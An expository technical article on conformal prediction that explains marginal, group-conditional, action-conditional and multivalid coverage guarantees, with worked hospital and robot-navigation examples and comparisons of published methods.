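# Conditioning coverage guarantees on the deciding system's own actions

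## Coverage guarantees, averages and conditioning events

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a model's prediction into a prediction set, which is a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one at a rate the user picks beforehand. A diagnostic model might report "pneumonia or bronchitis" instead of a single disease, and a model of a drug's effect might report a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. Coverage is the rate at which the sets contain the true outcome, and miscoverage is the rate at which they miss it. The methods need no assumption about the quality of the underlying model, so they are attractive when people act on predictions from software they cannot analyse.

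The standard coverage guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases but doesn't specify how the errors are distributed among them. This matters when a system acts on its predictions, because the errors may be concentrated in the cases where it takes its riskiest action. One remedy is to require the coverage rate separately on chosen subsets of cases, called conditioning events. Some of these subsets are defined before the system does anything, such as patients over 65. Subsets that depend on the system's own choices, such as patients for whom it recommended surgery, are much harder to handle.

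### From scores to a threshold

Split conformal prediction is the version that practitioners use most. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) describe it in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The user trains a model on one part of the data and uses it to define a score s(x, y), which is large when the outcome y looks odd for a case with features x. For numerical predictions, the usual score is the distance between the prediction and the outcome. A second part of the data, the calibration set, contains n cases not used in training. The method computes their scores, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes as its threshold the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate. For a new case with features X, the prediction set C(X) contains every outcome whose score does not exceed the threshold.

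With 99 calibration patients and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest error, because 0.95 × (99 + 1) = 95. If that error is 4 mmHg, the interval for every new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus 4 mmHg.

The guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α. Its proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, as with independent draws from one distribution. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, and the set misses Y only if that score is one of the five largest. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because its large errors raise the threshold and widen the sets.

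With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the position needed for a 95% target is beyond the end of the list, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every outcome. The 95% is an average over the calibration sets one might have drawn. For independent data without tied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets. Its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points with 99 cases and 0.7 with 1,000.

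### What an average allows

Suppose a hospital system with a 95% coverage guarantee is used for 1,000 patients. It recommends routine care for 900 of them, and its prediction sets miss the true outcome for 2% of these, or 18 patients. It recommends surgery for the other 100, and the sets miss for 30% of these, or 30 patients. The total is 48 misses, a rate of 4.8%, so the guarantee holds even though coverage is 70% for the patients recommended surgery.

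A 95% target allows 50 misses in 1,000 cases. If 100 of those patients had surgery, all 50 misses could fall on them, which would reduce their coverage to 50%. If only 50 had surgery, the sets could miss for all of them. In general, a group that makes up a share p of cases can have a miscoverage rate as high as α/p without breaking the marginal guarantee.

Researchers have long recognised the problem. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a 5% error rate that averages 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both could object to the 5% figure. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, motivate their work with surgery, where a policy may look safe on average because safe decisions elsewhere offset the risks of operating. Medical users can still overlook the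 problem. Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, describes a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that presents conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". Although the prediction set depends on the patient's data, the 95% coverage is an average over the population.

### Why no method can cover every patient separately

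Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee 95% coverage at every possible value of the features, which would let each patient apply the figure to their own case. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved this in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk gave a version that also covers classification.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Suppose a method achieves coverage at every x, whatever the distribution of the data, and the features vary continuously, so no exact patient profile ever recurs. Let x be any profile and y any outcome, however absurd. Now suppose the true distribution is altered slightly so that, with a tiny probability ε, it produces a patient with profile x and outcome y. Under the altered distribution, x has positive probability and its outcome is always y, so the method's set at x must contain y with probability at least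 1 − α. But a sample of n cases includes this added patient with probability at most nε, so if ε is small enough, the method must behave in nearly the same way under both distributions. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the set at x must also contain y with probability at least 1 − α under the original distribution. Because y was arbitrary, the same holds for every outcome.

For numerical outcomes, this means sets of infinite expected length. For a choice among labels, the set must contain on average at least a fraction 1 − α of all the labels. At α = 0.05, a rule that randomly returns the set of all possible outcomes 95% of the time and the empty set otherwise does just as well. A method whose guarantee holds for every distribution must produce such large sets even on smooth, well-behaved data.

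Assumptions can restore part of the guarantee. Vovk mentions informative sets that have coverage at each x under a Gaussian linear model, and *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that comes close by assuming the scores follow a mixture distribution. Without such assumptions, the target has to be weaker.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a compromise that requires 95% coverage in every subgroup holding at least a tenth of the population, however the subgroup is defined. Running the ordinary method at 99.5% is a crude way to achieve this. Only 0.5% of all cases can then be misses, and even if they all fall in one tenth of the population, the miscoverage there is 5%. The paper proves that, for continuous features, essentially no narrower prediction sets meet the requirement.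 How much wider the sets become depends on the tails of the data. With normally distributed errors, the interval grows from 1.96 to 2.81 standard deviations on either side, about 43% wider. The increase can be far greater with heavy tails, and it rises as the protected groups get smaller. The crude method also widens the sets for everybody, without identifying which patients are hard to predict.

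### Groups fixed in advance

The events to condition on still have to be chosen. If a hospital lists a few age bands before it looks at the calibration data, it can easily guarantee coverage within each band by computing a separate threshold for it. Cases within a band are still exchangeable, so the ranking argument applies there unchanged. Each band needs its own calibration cases, and at a 95% target, a band with fewer than 19 gets prediction sets that contain every possible outcome.

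Giving each group its own threshold does not work directly when groups overlap, as "over 65" and "diabetic" do. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) handles overlap by finding the threshold through an optimisation problem that minimises the pinball loss. For a threshold θ and a score S, the loss is (1 − α)(S − θ) if S is at or above θ, and α(θ − S) if S is below it. At α = 5%, raising θ slightly reduces the loss by 0.95 per unit for every score above θ and increases it by 0.05 per unit for every score below. These changes balance when 5% of the scores lie above θ, so the threshold with the smallest total loss is the 95% quantile of the scores. Split conformal prediction therefore amounts to minimising pinball loss with a single adjustable number.

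Gibbs and colleagues give each group its own adjustable number and set a patient's threshold to the sum of the numbers for the patient's groups. They also include a trial score for the new patient in the fit, so that the fit treats the new case in the same way as the old ones. At the minimum, the decreases and increases in the loss from adjusting a number have to balance for each number separately, and hence within each group. This makes coverage at least 1 − α in every listed group. If the scores are continuous, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population. With ten groups, 9,999 calibration cases and a group that holds a tenth of the population, the excess is at most one percentage point.

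All of this depends on having the list before calibration begins. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the bins to be independent of the calibration data, and Vovk allows the categories to depend on the training data but not on the calibration data.

### Events that the system creates

An endogenous event is one whose membership depends on the system's own outputs or actions. The oldest example comes from probability forecasting. A forecast is calibrated (in a different sense from the calibration set above) if outcomes occur at the forecast rate among all the cases that receive that forecast. For example, it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. The forecaster's output determines which days count as "30% days". Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that calibration can mean little, since a forecaster who ignores all the evidence and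 announces the long-run average every day is perfectly calibrated.

A decision maker who cares about the average payoff takes the best response to a forecast, which is the action with the highest expected payoff if the forecast is true. One who wants protection against bad outcomes can apply the max-min rule to a prediction set and choose the action whose worst payoff over the set is highest. Under either rule, cases can be grouped by the action chosen, and an action-conditional guarantee requires coverage within each group.

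Some endogenous events are harmless. If the hospital recommends surgery by a rule that was fixed before calibration and ignores the prediction set, then "surgery recommended" is a function of the patient's features and can be treated like an age band. The problem becomes circular when the action depends on the set, because the threshold then determines the sets, the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine who belongs to the group for which the threshold has to be right. Zhu and colleagues call this a feedback loop and stress that the groups "are not predefined".

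A more detailed version of the surgery example shows how the loop works. Suppose each patient's growth is either benign or malignant. Monitoring has utility 8 if the growth is benign and 0 if it is malignant, while surgery has utility 3 if it is benign and 5 if it is malignant. Under the max-min rule, a patient whose prediction set contains only "benign" gets monitoring, and a patient whose set includes "malignant" gets surgery. The score of a diagnosis is one minus the probability that the model assigns to it, and the 1,000 patients are of three kinds.

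| Patients | Model's probability of malignancy | Actually malignant | Set at threshold 0.06 | Set at threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 70 | malignant | malignant |
| 500 | 6% | 15 | benign | benign or malignant |
| 400 | 1% | 3 | benign | benign |

Split conformal prediction at 95%, with a calibration set of the same make-up, puts the threshold at 0.06 and gives the earlier tally of 30 misses among 100 surgery patients and 18 among the 900 others. Raising the threshold to 0.94 gives the 500 patients in the middle row sets that contain both diagnoses, so the max-min rule moves them to surgery. The surgery group grows to 600, of whom 570, or exactly 95%, have sets that contain the true diagnosis. Coverage is above 99% among the 400 who stay on monitoring, so both actions meet the target. But the original 100 surgery patients have the same sets and the same 30 misses as before,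 and 485 people with benign growths now face an operation.

Setting a separate threshold for the group, the remedy for age bands, leads to the same loop. Among the original hundred surgery patients, the 95% threshold is 0.98, which widens their sets to include both diagnoses. With the payoffs above, they stay in surgery and the repair works. If an unnecessary operation were worth −2 instead of 3, the max-min rule would switch all hundred to monitoring, and the surgery group would be empty under the new threshold. A method for endogenous events has to find thresholds that achieve the target coverage in the groups those thresholds produce.

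The threshold of 0.94 met the guarantee through dilution, which means adding easy cases to an event without improving coverage on the hard ones. The surgery group reached 95% because it gained 500 patients whose sets were certain to contain the true outcome.

Steering happens earlier, when a system acts so that future situations are easier or less informative than they would otherwise have been. A system that sends difficult patients to another hospital, or skips the test that would have revealed a complication, can have excellent coverage on the outcomes it still has to predict.

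Exchangeability rules out steering, because it treats the next case as another draw from the same pool whatever the system did before. Simeone explicitly makes the corresponding assumption that the agent cannot modify its environment. Some methods, such as adaptive conformal inference, drop exchangeability and adjust the threshold after each observed error, and they can run in settings where earlier actions shape later cases. A method may keep its guarantee in such a setting and still not discourage the system from shaping those cases to its own advantage. The questions are therefore which guarantees can hold separately on the events that a system creates through its actions, thresholds, selections and abstentions, and whether any of them stops the system from meeting its target by steering into easy situations.

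## Conformal controllers and long-run loss bounds for each action

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts its prediction sets after each observed outcome, so it doesn't need exchangeable data. It guarantees that, whatever the data, the share of misses in the rounds that actually occurred approaches the target α over a long run. The same feedback can control other losses, such as failed grasps by a factory robot, so it can apply directly to a system's decisions.

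### Correcting the threshold after every round

The original method adjusts the nominal error rate. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) analyses a closely related version that adjusts the threshold itself. The threshold rises by η(1 − α) after a miss and falls by ηα after a hit, where η is a step size the user picks. At α = 5%, 19 hits cancel one miss. These updates are a form of online gradient descent on each round's pinball loss.

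Over T rounds, the threshold's net movement is η × (number of misses − αT). Suppose all scores lie between 0 and B. If the threshold is above B, the set contains every outcome and cannot miss, so the threshold falls. If the threshold is below 0, the set is empty and always misses, so the threshold rises. The net movement therefore stays bounded as T grows, and the miss rate approaches α. If the threshold starts at 0, the miss rate differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). With B = 1 and η = 0.05, that is 21/T, or 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 rounds.

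Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, show that this argument applies much more generally. For gradient descent with a constant step size η, the average gradient over T rounds equals the parameter's starting value minus its final value, divided by ηT. They define gradient equilibrium as this average tending to zero, which happens exactly when the parameter grows more slowly than T. For the pinball loss, gradient equilibrium means correct long-run coverage.

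A parameter can satisfy gradient equilibrium without ever being close to its best value. If the loss is |θ| in every round, a θ that alternates between −1 and 1 has an average gradient of about zero but never comes near the optimum at 0. Similarly, a threshold can have the right long-run coverage while swinging between far too high and far too low.

### Controlling the loss from decisions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same correction to decisions, without constructing prediction sets at all. The system has a family of decision rules indexed by a number λ, from cautious (low) to aggressive (high). In round t it observes a situation xₜ and acts by the rule for the current value λₜ. The outcome then determines a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1. If ε is the average loss that the user will tolerate, the update is

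λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ).

The controller makes the next decision more cautious after a loss above ε and more aggressive after a loss below it. In one of the paper's simulations, λ is the speed of a conveyor belt, the loss is the share of items that a robot fails to grasp, and ε is 5%. The controller did as well as a comparison method that was given in advance the speed that produces 5% failures.

The guarantee needs one assumption, which Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". There must be a level λsafe and a number of rounds K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λsafe for K rounds in a row, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε, whatever situations and outcomes occur. Letting K exceed 1 allows for delays, since even a very cautious robot may need several time steps to change course. Prediction sets satisfy the assumption with K = 1, because the set of all outcomes always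 contains the true one. For physical decisions, showing that a safe rule exists requires domain knowledge.

The proof starts by adding up the updates from round 1 to round t. All the intermediate values of λ cancel, which leaves

average loss = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt).

It remains to show that λ cannot fall too far. One round lowers it by at most η. Suppose that λ drops below λsafe − Kη for the first time. A fall of that depth takes time, so the system must have spent the previous K rounds below λsafe. By assumption, the average loss over those K rounds was at most ε, so λ ended them no lower than it began. It was therefore already below λsafe − Kη at the start of the K rounds, which contradicts the claim that this was the first time. Hence λ never goes below λsafe − Kη, and

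average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λsafe)/η + K)/t

for every t from K onwards. The theorem also requires λ₁ to be at least λsafe − η, but a lower start changes only the constant. For example, if λ₁ is 2 above λsafe, η is 0.05 and K is 10, the constant is 2/0.05 + 10 = 50. After 10,000 rounds, the average loss can exceed ε by at most 0.005.

The proof does not depend on how the next situation arises, whether by a random draw, an adversary's choice or the system's last action. The bound therefore also holds for a system that influences which situations it faces, but it does not discourage steering. The system's influence matters only for the safety assumption, which must also cover the situations the system causes. For example, a robot that drives into a dense crowd may have no safe move left, however low λ goes.

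The update also lets rounds without loss offset later losses. Each such round raises λ by ηε. After 1,000 of them at ε = 0.05, λ is 50η higher, and if hazards then return, it can take 53 rounds of maximum loss to bring λ back to its starting value. The average loss over all 1,053 rounds is 5.03%, almost exactly the target. Adaptive conformal inference limits this build-up because a low enough threshold produces empty sets, which are certain to miss. A general decision problem has no such limit unless some aggressive setting is certain to cause losses.

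### Crossing a crowd of pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues' main experiment in 2023 used the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos of pedestrians. They placed a simulated robot in one crowded video, with a fixed start and goal. At each step, a model predicted where the pedestrians would go, and the robot planned a smooth path that balanced progress towards the goal against distance from the predicted positions. λ was the weight on keeping away from people, so a higher λ meant more caution, and the signs in the update changed to match. The loss was minus the distance to the nearest person, and the target was an average distance of at least 2 metres.

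The comparison planners were an aggressive one with λ = 0, a conservative one with a large fixed weight, and one that used adaptive conformal inference to build prediction sets for the pedestrians' future positions and avoided those sets.

| Planner | Step size η | Time to goal (s) | Collision | Closest approach (m) | Average distance to nearest person (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | none | 8.6 | yes | 0.16 | 4.06 |
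| Prediction sets | 0 | 27.2 | yes | 0.08 | 5.20 |
| Prediction sets | 0.01 | 26.7 | yes | 0.80 | 4.58 |
| Prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 | yes | 0.79 | 4.77 |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 | yes | 0.61 | 3.30 |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 | no | 1.14 | 3.79 |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 | no | 1.12 | 3.99 |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 | no | 1.27 | 3.60 |
| Conservative | none | never arrived | no | 2.27 | 5.99 to 6.29 |

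For the conservative planner, the last column gives the median distance followed by the mean.

With a step size of 100 or more, the controller reached the goal without a collision and took 30 to 35% less time than the fastest planner that used prediction sets. The prediction sets grew after every wrong prediction, even one about a pedestrian far from the robot's path. They sometimes blocked every route, and pedestrians then walked into the stationary robot.

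The experiment covers one crossing in one video, and the distances make it weak support for the theorem. Every planner kept an average distance well above 2 metres, even the aggressive one, which ignored people and came within 16 cm of someone. The controller with η = 50 averaged 3.3 metres and still had a collision. The safe controller runs differed from the unsafe one in how fast λ reacted when somebody came close, which a long-run average does not measure. The recorded pedestrians also could not react to the robot, so the experiment provides no evidence about systems that change other people's behaviour.

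Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, later used λ to tighten or loosen a collision-avoidance constraint for robots in the same dataset. Their theorem bounds the average effect of prediction errors on that constraint, so it too allows a short run of large violations.

### A separate λ for each action

A third simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues shows why an average over all rounds can mislead when actions differ in risk. Every hour, a trading program forms an interval for a stock's next return, with a width that depends on λ. It buys if the whole interval is above zero, sells short if it is all below zero, and otherwise does nothing. The loss is the money lost in that hour, which is zero if the program does nothing. The controller kept annual losses at the 25% limit with both a good and a bad forecasting model. But the average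 includes the idle hours, which can offset heavy losses on short sales.

Zhu and colleagues observe that such methods typically do not condition on the selected action, and suggest combining the two in future work. No published theorem for conformal controllers appears to give a separate bound for each of several executed actions. The following derivation shows how much the telescoping argument can prove.

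Give each action a its own λₐ, and update it only in the rounds where a occurs, by the same rule as before. Let Tₐ be the number of those rounds. Adding up only the updates to λₐ gives

average loss over the uses of a = ε + (first λₐ − latest λₐ)/(ηTₐ).

This is pure bookkeeping, so it holds however the system chose its actions. Turning it into a bound requires a safety assumption for the action itself: any K successive uses of a with λₐ at or below λsafe must have an average loss of at most ε. The earlier proof then works with uses of a in place of rounds, and the average loss for a is at most

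ε + ((first λₐ − λsafe)/η + K)/Tₐ.

Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani prove bounds of the same form for groups that do not overlap. Gradient descent then runs separately for each group and updates only when that group occurs. They use this to remove the bias of a hospital length-of-stay model within each ethnic group.

The bound is loose for rarely used actions because its slack is a constant divided by Tₐ, the number of times the action is used. With the earlier constant of 50, the slack is 0.005 over 10,000 rounds but 0.5 for an action used 100 times. At ε = 0.05, the bound then permits that action an average loss of 0.55. Equivalently, each action may accumulate 50 units of loss beyond ε per use, so ten actions may together accumulate 500 excess units. A rare and dangerous action such as surgery gets the same allowance as a common one but spreads it over far fewer uses.

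If the system drops an action after a bad run, the bound for that action never improves. An action dropped after 60 uses keeps a bound of 0.05 + 50/60, or 88%. A larger step size reduces the constant. With η = 1 it falls from 50 to 12, but then three bad uses are enough to move λₐ from its starting value to the safe level.

The safety assumption is also more demanding for a single action than for a whole system. An ordinary controller can become safe by switching to a harmless action, such as stopping the robot, but the λ for driving forward has to make driving forward safe, perhaps by lowering the speed, or else prevent it. In the trading example, caution widens the interval until it always contains zero, and the program stops selling short. The assumption then holds trivially, because the program makes no short sales at the cautious setting, but the λ for short selling never changes again.

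### Proposed and executed actions

Whether separate controllers cause a circularity depends on when the system settles the action. Suppose a planner proposes an action without looking at any λ, and the λ for that action then determines how cautiously the system proceeds. The proposal fixes the round's group before λ has any effect, so each controller handles its own sequence of rounds. But the guarantee then applies to patients for whom surgery was proposed, who may include some the system decided not to operate on.

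Grouping by the executed action is harder because the thresholds and groups again depend on each other. In the earlier surgery example, with an unnecessary operation worth −2, surgery's threshold of 0.98 moves the hundred highest-risk patients to monitoring. Monitoring's threshold of 0.06 then moves them back to surgery, so neither action is consistent with its own threshold.

The system can avoid this problem by judging each action by its own prediction set. It finds surgery's worst payoff over surgery's set and monitoring's worst payoff over monitoring's set, takes the action with the higher worst payoff, and updates only that action's threshold. This rule always produces a decision, and since the set of all outcomes always contains the true one, the safety assumption holds with K = 1. The derivation above therefore bounds each action's miscoverage over the cases where the system takes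 it, for any sequence of cases.

The bound has the same defect as before. A run of misses after surgery widens surgery's set, which lowers its worst payoff and makes the system less likely to choose it. This design therefore normally drops an action after a bad run. Any change in a threshold can also move patients between groups, so surgery's coverage can still improve through dilution.

### Groups known before the prediction

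The system takes one action per round, so actions do not overlap. But a hospital may want guarantees for both proposed actions and patient groups, and separate controllers would then give a single patient several thresholds. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* that using the largest threshold is likely to make the prediction sets too wide.

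Group-conditional adaptive conformal inference produces one threshold instead. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) builds it as Gibbs, Cherian and Candès do, by adding up one number θᵢ for each of the patient's groups, but its algorithm starts all k numbers at zero and learns them from feedback. After a miss, the algorithm adds η(1 − α) to the number of every group that contains the patient, and after a hit it subtracts ηα from each of them.

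The updates again cancel when added up, so coverage in group i over its Tᵢ rounds differs from 1 − α by at most the largest final |θ| divided by ηTᵢ. With overlapping groups, however, two numbers might drift far in opposite directions while their sum stays moderate. Ramalingam and colleagues could show only that the numbers grow no faster than the square root of T, which makes the coverage error at most of order √(T(k + 1/η))/Tᵢ, for scores between 0 and 1.

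With ten groups, η = 1, a 95% target and 10,000 rounds, the paper's bound for a group that appears in 1,000 rounds is about 33 percentage points. If the groups did not overlap, separate thresholds would reduce it to 0.2 points. Results on stock-volatility, aircraft-wing noise and census data were much better than the bound. The numbers stayed small, and the coverage error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/T. The paper conjectures a much stronger bound for groups with all-or-nothing membership. For fractional membership, it proves that growth at rate √T is possible.

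Later work has improved the rates. Bharti and colleagues replace the step size with a betting scheme whose error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of groups instead of the square root. On data about intensive-care stays and share prices, its coverage fell 1 to 2 percentage points short of the target. They also discuss a 2026 method by Lyu and Cheung whose bound does not grow with T, but the constant in that bound doubles with every added group. With 25 groups, it becomes tighter than the original bound only after about 45 trillion rounds.

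These changes keep the restriction that matters for actions, which is that a patient's groups must be determined before the algorithm of Ramalingam and colleagues can compute the threshold. Their coverage theorem therefore applies only to "prediction-independent" groups, whose membership may depend on the patient's features and on earlier rounds, but not on the current threshold. The group "patients whose last treatment was surgery" qualifies, even though the system chose that treatment, but "patients who get surgery today because of today's prediction set" does not. For groups that depend on the current threshold, the paper uses swap regret, which measures how much the system could have gained by replacing every use of one threshold with another.

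The nearest published theorem about executed decisions covers only the choice between reporting a prediction set and staying silent. In *Online selective conformal inference*, Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025) let this choice depend on the current threshold and update the threshold only in rounds with a report. With a constant step size γ and scores between 0 and B, the miss rate among N reports is at most α + (B/γ + 1)/N for any sequence of cases. This has the same form as the bound for each action, with reporting as the action, but it guarantees nothing about the silent rounds.

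Their algorithm can also get stuck if it reports only when the prediction set is informative enough. A run of errors can push the threshold so high that the algorithm stops reporting, and the threshold moves only after a report. Humbert and colleagues prove that any method that combines a bound for every possible sequence with non-trivial prediction sets carries this risk. They recommend restarting the algorithm with the data collected so far. But each restart begins a new count with a new allowance for errors, and their convergence results after a restart assume that future cases are independent of the past. That assumption fails when the system's own actions shape those cases.

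## Coverage conditional on the threshold the system chose

The simplest event a system creates is the set of rounds in which it used a particular threshold. Requiring coverage on each of these events blocks a trick that satisfies any guarantee about the long-run average. With a 90% target, a system can output the set of all possible outcomes in nine rounds out of ten and the empty set in the tenth. Coverage is then 90% on any data, because only the full set contains the true outcome, but the sets carry no information about any case. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) call this strategy "cheating" in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. It fails when coverage is measured separately for each threshold, because coverage is 100% at the highest threshold and 0% at the lowest.

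### Threshold-calibrated and multivalid coverage

Suppose that all scores lie between 0 and 1, and divide this range into m equal buckets. Thresholds have threshold-calibrated coverage if, for every bucket, coverage is close to 1 − α in the rounds whose threshold fell in that bucket. The permitted error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of those rounds. No method can improve on that rate, because even if every set had exactly a 90% chance of containing the outcome, coverage over 100 rounds would have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Coverage can also be too high, so a bucket with 100% coverage fails the definition.

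Multivalid coverage also conditions on groups that the user defines by features, such as "over 65" and "diabetic". The groups may overlap, and coverage must be close to 1 − α for every combination of a group and a threshold bucket. Group-conditional adaptive conformal inference does not guarantee this, because its theorem excludes groups that depend on the current threshold.

*Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for prediction intervals, but its algorithm had to solve a very large optimisation problem in every round. The algorithm's error bound for a combination that occurs in n of T rounds was also of order √T/n. For a combination that occurs in 100 of 10,000 rounds, √T/n equals 1, which does not constrain a coverage rate, whereas 1/√n equals 0.1.

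### An algorithm that balances neighbouring buckets

Bastani and colleagues found a much faster algorithm, MVP (short for "multivalid prediction"). For every combination of a group and a bucket, it stores the number of rounds n and a running coverage error V. A hit raises V by α and a miss lowers it by 1 − α, so V is positive where coverage has been too high. When a new patient arrives, the algorithm takes four steps:

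1. For each bucket, it computes a number C by adding up (e^(ηV/f(n)) − e^(−ηV/f(n)))/f(n) over the patient's groups. Here η is a small constant and f(n) grows slightly faster than √n. C is positive if the bucket has had too much coverage in these groups and negative if it has had too little, and large errors weigh heavily.
2. If C is positive for every bucket, the threshold is 0, which almost always produces a miss. If C is negative for every bucket, the threshold is 1, which always produces a hit.
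3. Otherwise, there are two neighbouring buckets where C has opposite signs or is zero. The algorithm tosses a weighted coin to choose between a threshold at their shared boundary and one just below it.
4. Once it has seen the outcome, it updates n and V for the chosen bucket in all of the patient's groups.

The method works because of the coin toss in the third step. Suppose two buckets meet at 0.4, with C = 2 for the lower one and C = −1 for the upper one. The algorithm then uses 0.3999 with probability 1/3 and 0.4 with probability 2/3. The coin determines which bucket the round counts towards, but it hardly ever affects whether the prediction set contains the true outcome, because the two thresholds give practically the same set. A hit adds to the lower bucket's surplus or reduces the upper bucket's deficit, and a miss does the opposite. Weighted by C, the expected effect is proportional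 to 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, whether the round is a hit or a miss.

If the system chose a bucket without randomness, an opponent who could predict the choice could add a hit whenever that bucket already had too many hits, or a miss whenever it had too few. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026) point out in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* that no deterministic algorithm can achieve low swap regret, a closely related goal defined below.

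The proof tracks the sum of e^(ηV/f(n)) + e^(−ηV/f(n)) over all combinations of groups and buckets, which becomes very large if even one combination has a large error. In each round, the coin toss keeps the main part of the sum's expected increase near zero, leaving a correction proportional to 1/f(n)². Because f(n)² grows slightly faster than n, these corrections add up to a finite amount however long the process runs. This limits the total, so the expected coverage error in every combination is at most c × f(n)/n, which is roughly c/√n up to a logarithmic factor.

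The constant c is large. For k groups and m buckets, it is √(4K × km × ln(km)), where K is at least 1. With 40 buckets and a single group containing everyone, c is at least 24, and the bound gives no information about a bucket until the algorithm has used that bucket about 5,000 times. Bastani and colleagues believe that the dependence on the numbers of groups and buckets comes from their proof, not the algorithm.

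The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses each round's distribution of scores after seeing every earlier threshold, so it covers systems whose past choices affect later cases. But the adversary cannot know the current coin toss, and the distribution must be smooth, meaning that the score has only a small probability ρ of falling in any very short interval. If scores often fell between 0.3999 and 0.4, the two thresholds would produce different results and the balancing would fail. The bound on c therefore includes an extra term, ρT. The user can make the gap between the two thresholds as narrow as necessary without any drawback, and can also smooth the scores by adding a little random noise.

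### Comparison with adaptive conformal inference

Bastani and colleagues compared MVP with adaptive conformal inference on 5,283 daily prices of AMD shares from 2000 to 2020. A standard statistical model predicted each day's volatility, and the coverage target was 90%. Both methods came close to the target over all days, with adaptive conformal inference slightly closer. Its thresholds fluctuated continuously, while MVP settled on a few values until the scores drifted away from them.

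In a second test, the researchers numbered the trading days and defined 20 overlapping groups, containing the days divisible by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. They added noise to the returns in each group. MVP's coverage stayed near 90% in every group, while that of adaptive conformal inference fell short in most, by as much as 10 to 20 percentage points. This shortfall is unsurprising because adaptive conformal inference had no information about the groups.

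The most revealing test used artificial scores that rose from 0 to 0.5 in equal steps, so each was higher than all those before it. Split conformal prediction would have missed every time. Adaptive conformal inference reached its target by something close to the all-or-nothing trick. Its threshold was at the maximum on most days but occasionally dropped below the current score, which caused a miss, and then went back up. If the score is the distance between prediction and outcome, the interval's width is twice the threshold. The average width, out of a possible 2, was 1.839 for adaptive conformal inference and 0.526 for MVP. Setting each threshold equal to the day's score, which would require knowing the score in advance, would have given an average of 0.5.

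The scores in this test followed a fixed sequence with no randomness, which violates the smoothness condition, so MVP did well where its theorem does not apply. None of these comparisons reports coverage for each bucket, which is what the theorem is about. With 40 buckets and 5,283 days, the theorem would have guaranteed almost nothing for a typical bucket even if it had applied.

The additional guarantee seems to make prediction sets only slightly larger on well-behaved data. On 30,000 ImageNet photographs, MVP's prediction sets contained 2.14 labels on average with 90.2% coverage, compared with 2.05 labels and 90.5% coverage for a conformal method designed for image classification.

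### Low regret without coverage

Pinball loss is smallest on average at the right quantile of the scores, so one might expect a method that keeps this loss low to have the right coverage. The usual measure is external regret, the total loss of the thresholds a system used minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. A method has "no external regret" if this difference grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

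Ramalingam and colleagues show with a simple example that external regret is the wrong measure. The target coverage is 50%. In odd rounds the system uses a threshold of 0.4 and the score is 0.5, and in even rounds it uses 0.9 and the score is 1. At this target, the pinball loss is half the distance between threshold and score, so the system loses 0.05 per round. The best a fixed threshold can do is lose 0.125 per round, which a threshold of 0.75 achieves. After 1,000 rounds the system's external regret is −75, meaning its total loss is 75 lower than that of the best fixed threshold. But its coverage is zero, because its threshold was below the score in every round.

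The same can happen at higher targets. With the same scores and a 90% target, thresholds of 0.48 and 0.98 again give zero coverage, yet they lose 0.018 per round, while the best fixed threshold loses 0.025.

This is possible because the system can vary its threshold with the situation and the benchmark cannot. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low external regret implies correct coverage if the data are independent draws from one smooth distribution and the system ignores the features. Once the threshold depends on the features, low regret no longer guarantees correct coverage, even for independent draws. Suppose that half of all patients are of type A and always have a score of 0.5, and the other half are of type B and always have a score of 1. A system that uses a threshold of 0.4 for type A and 0.9 for type B reproduces the example. Some methods limit the regret over every stretch of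 consecutive rounds, but *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* notes that low pinball regret does not directly guarantee coverage for these methods either.

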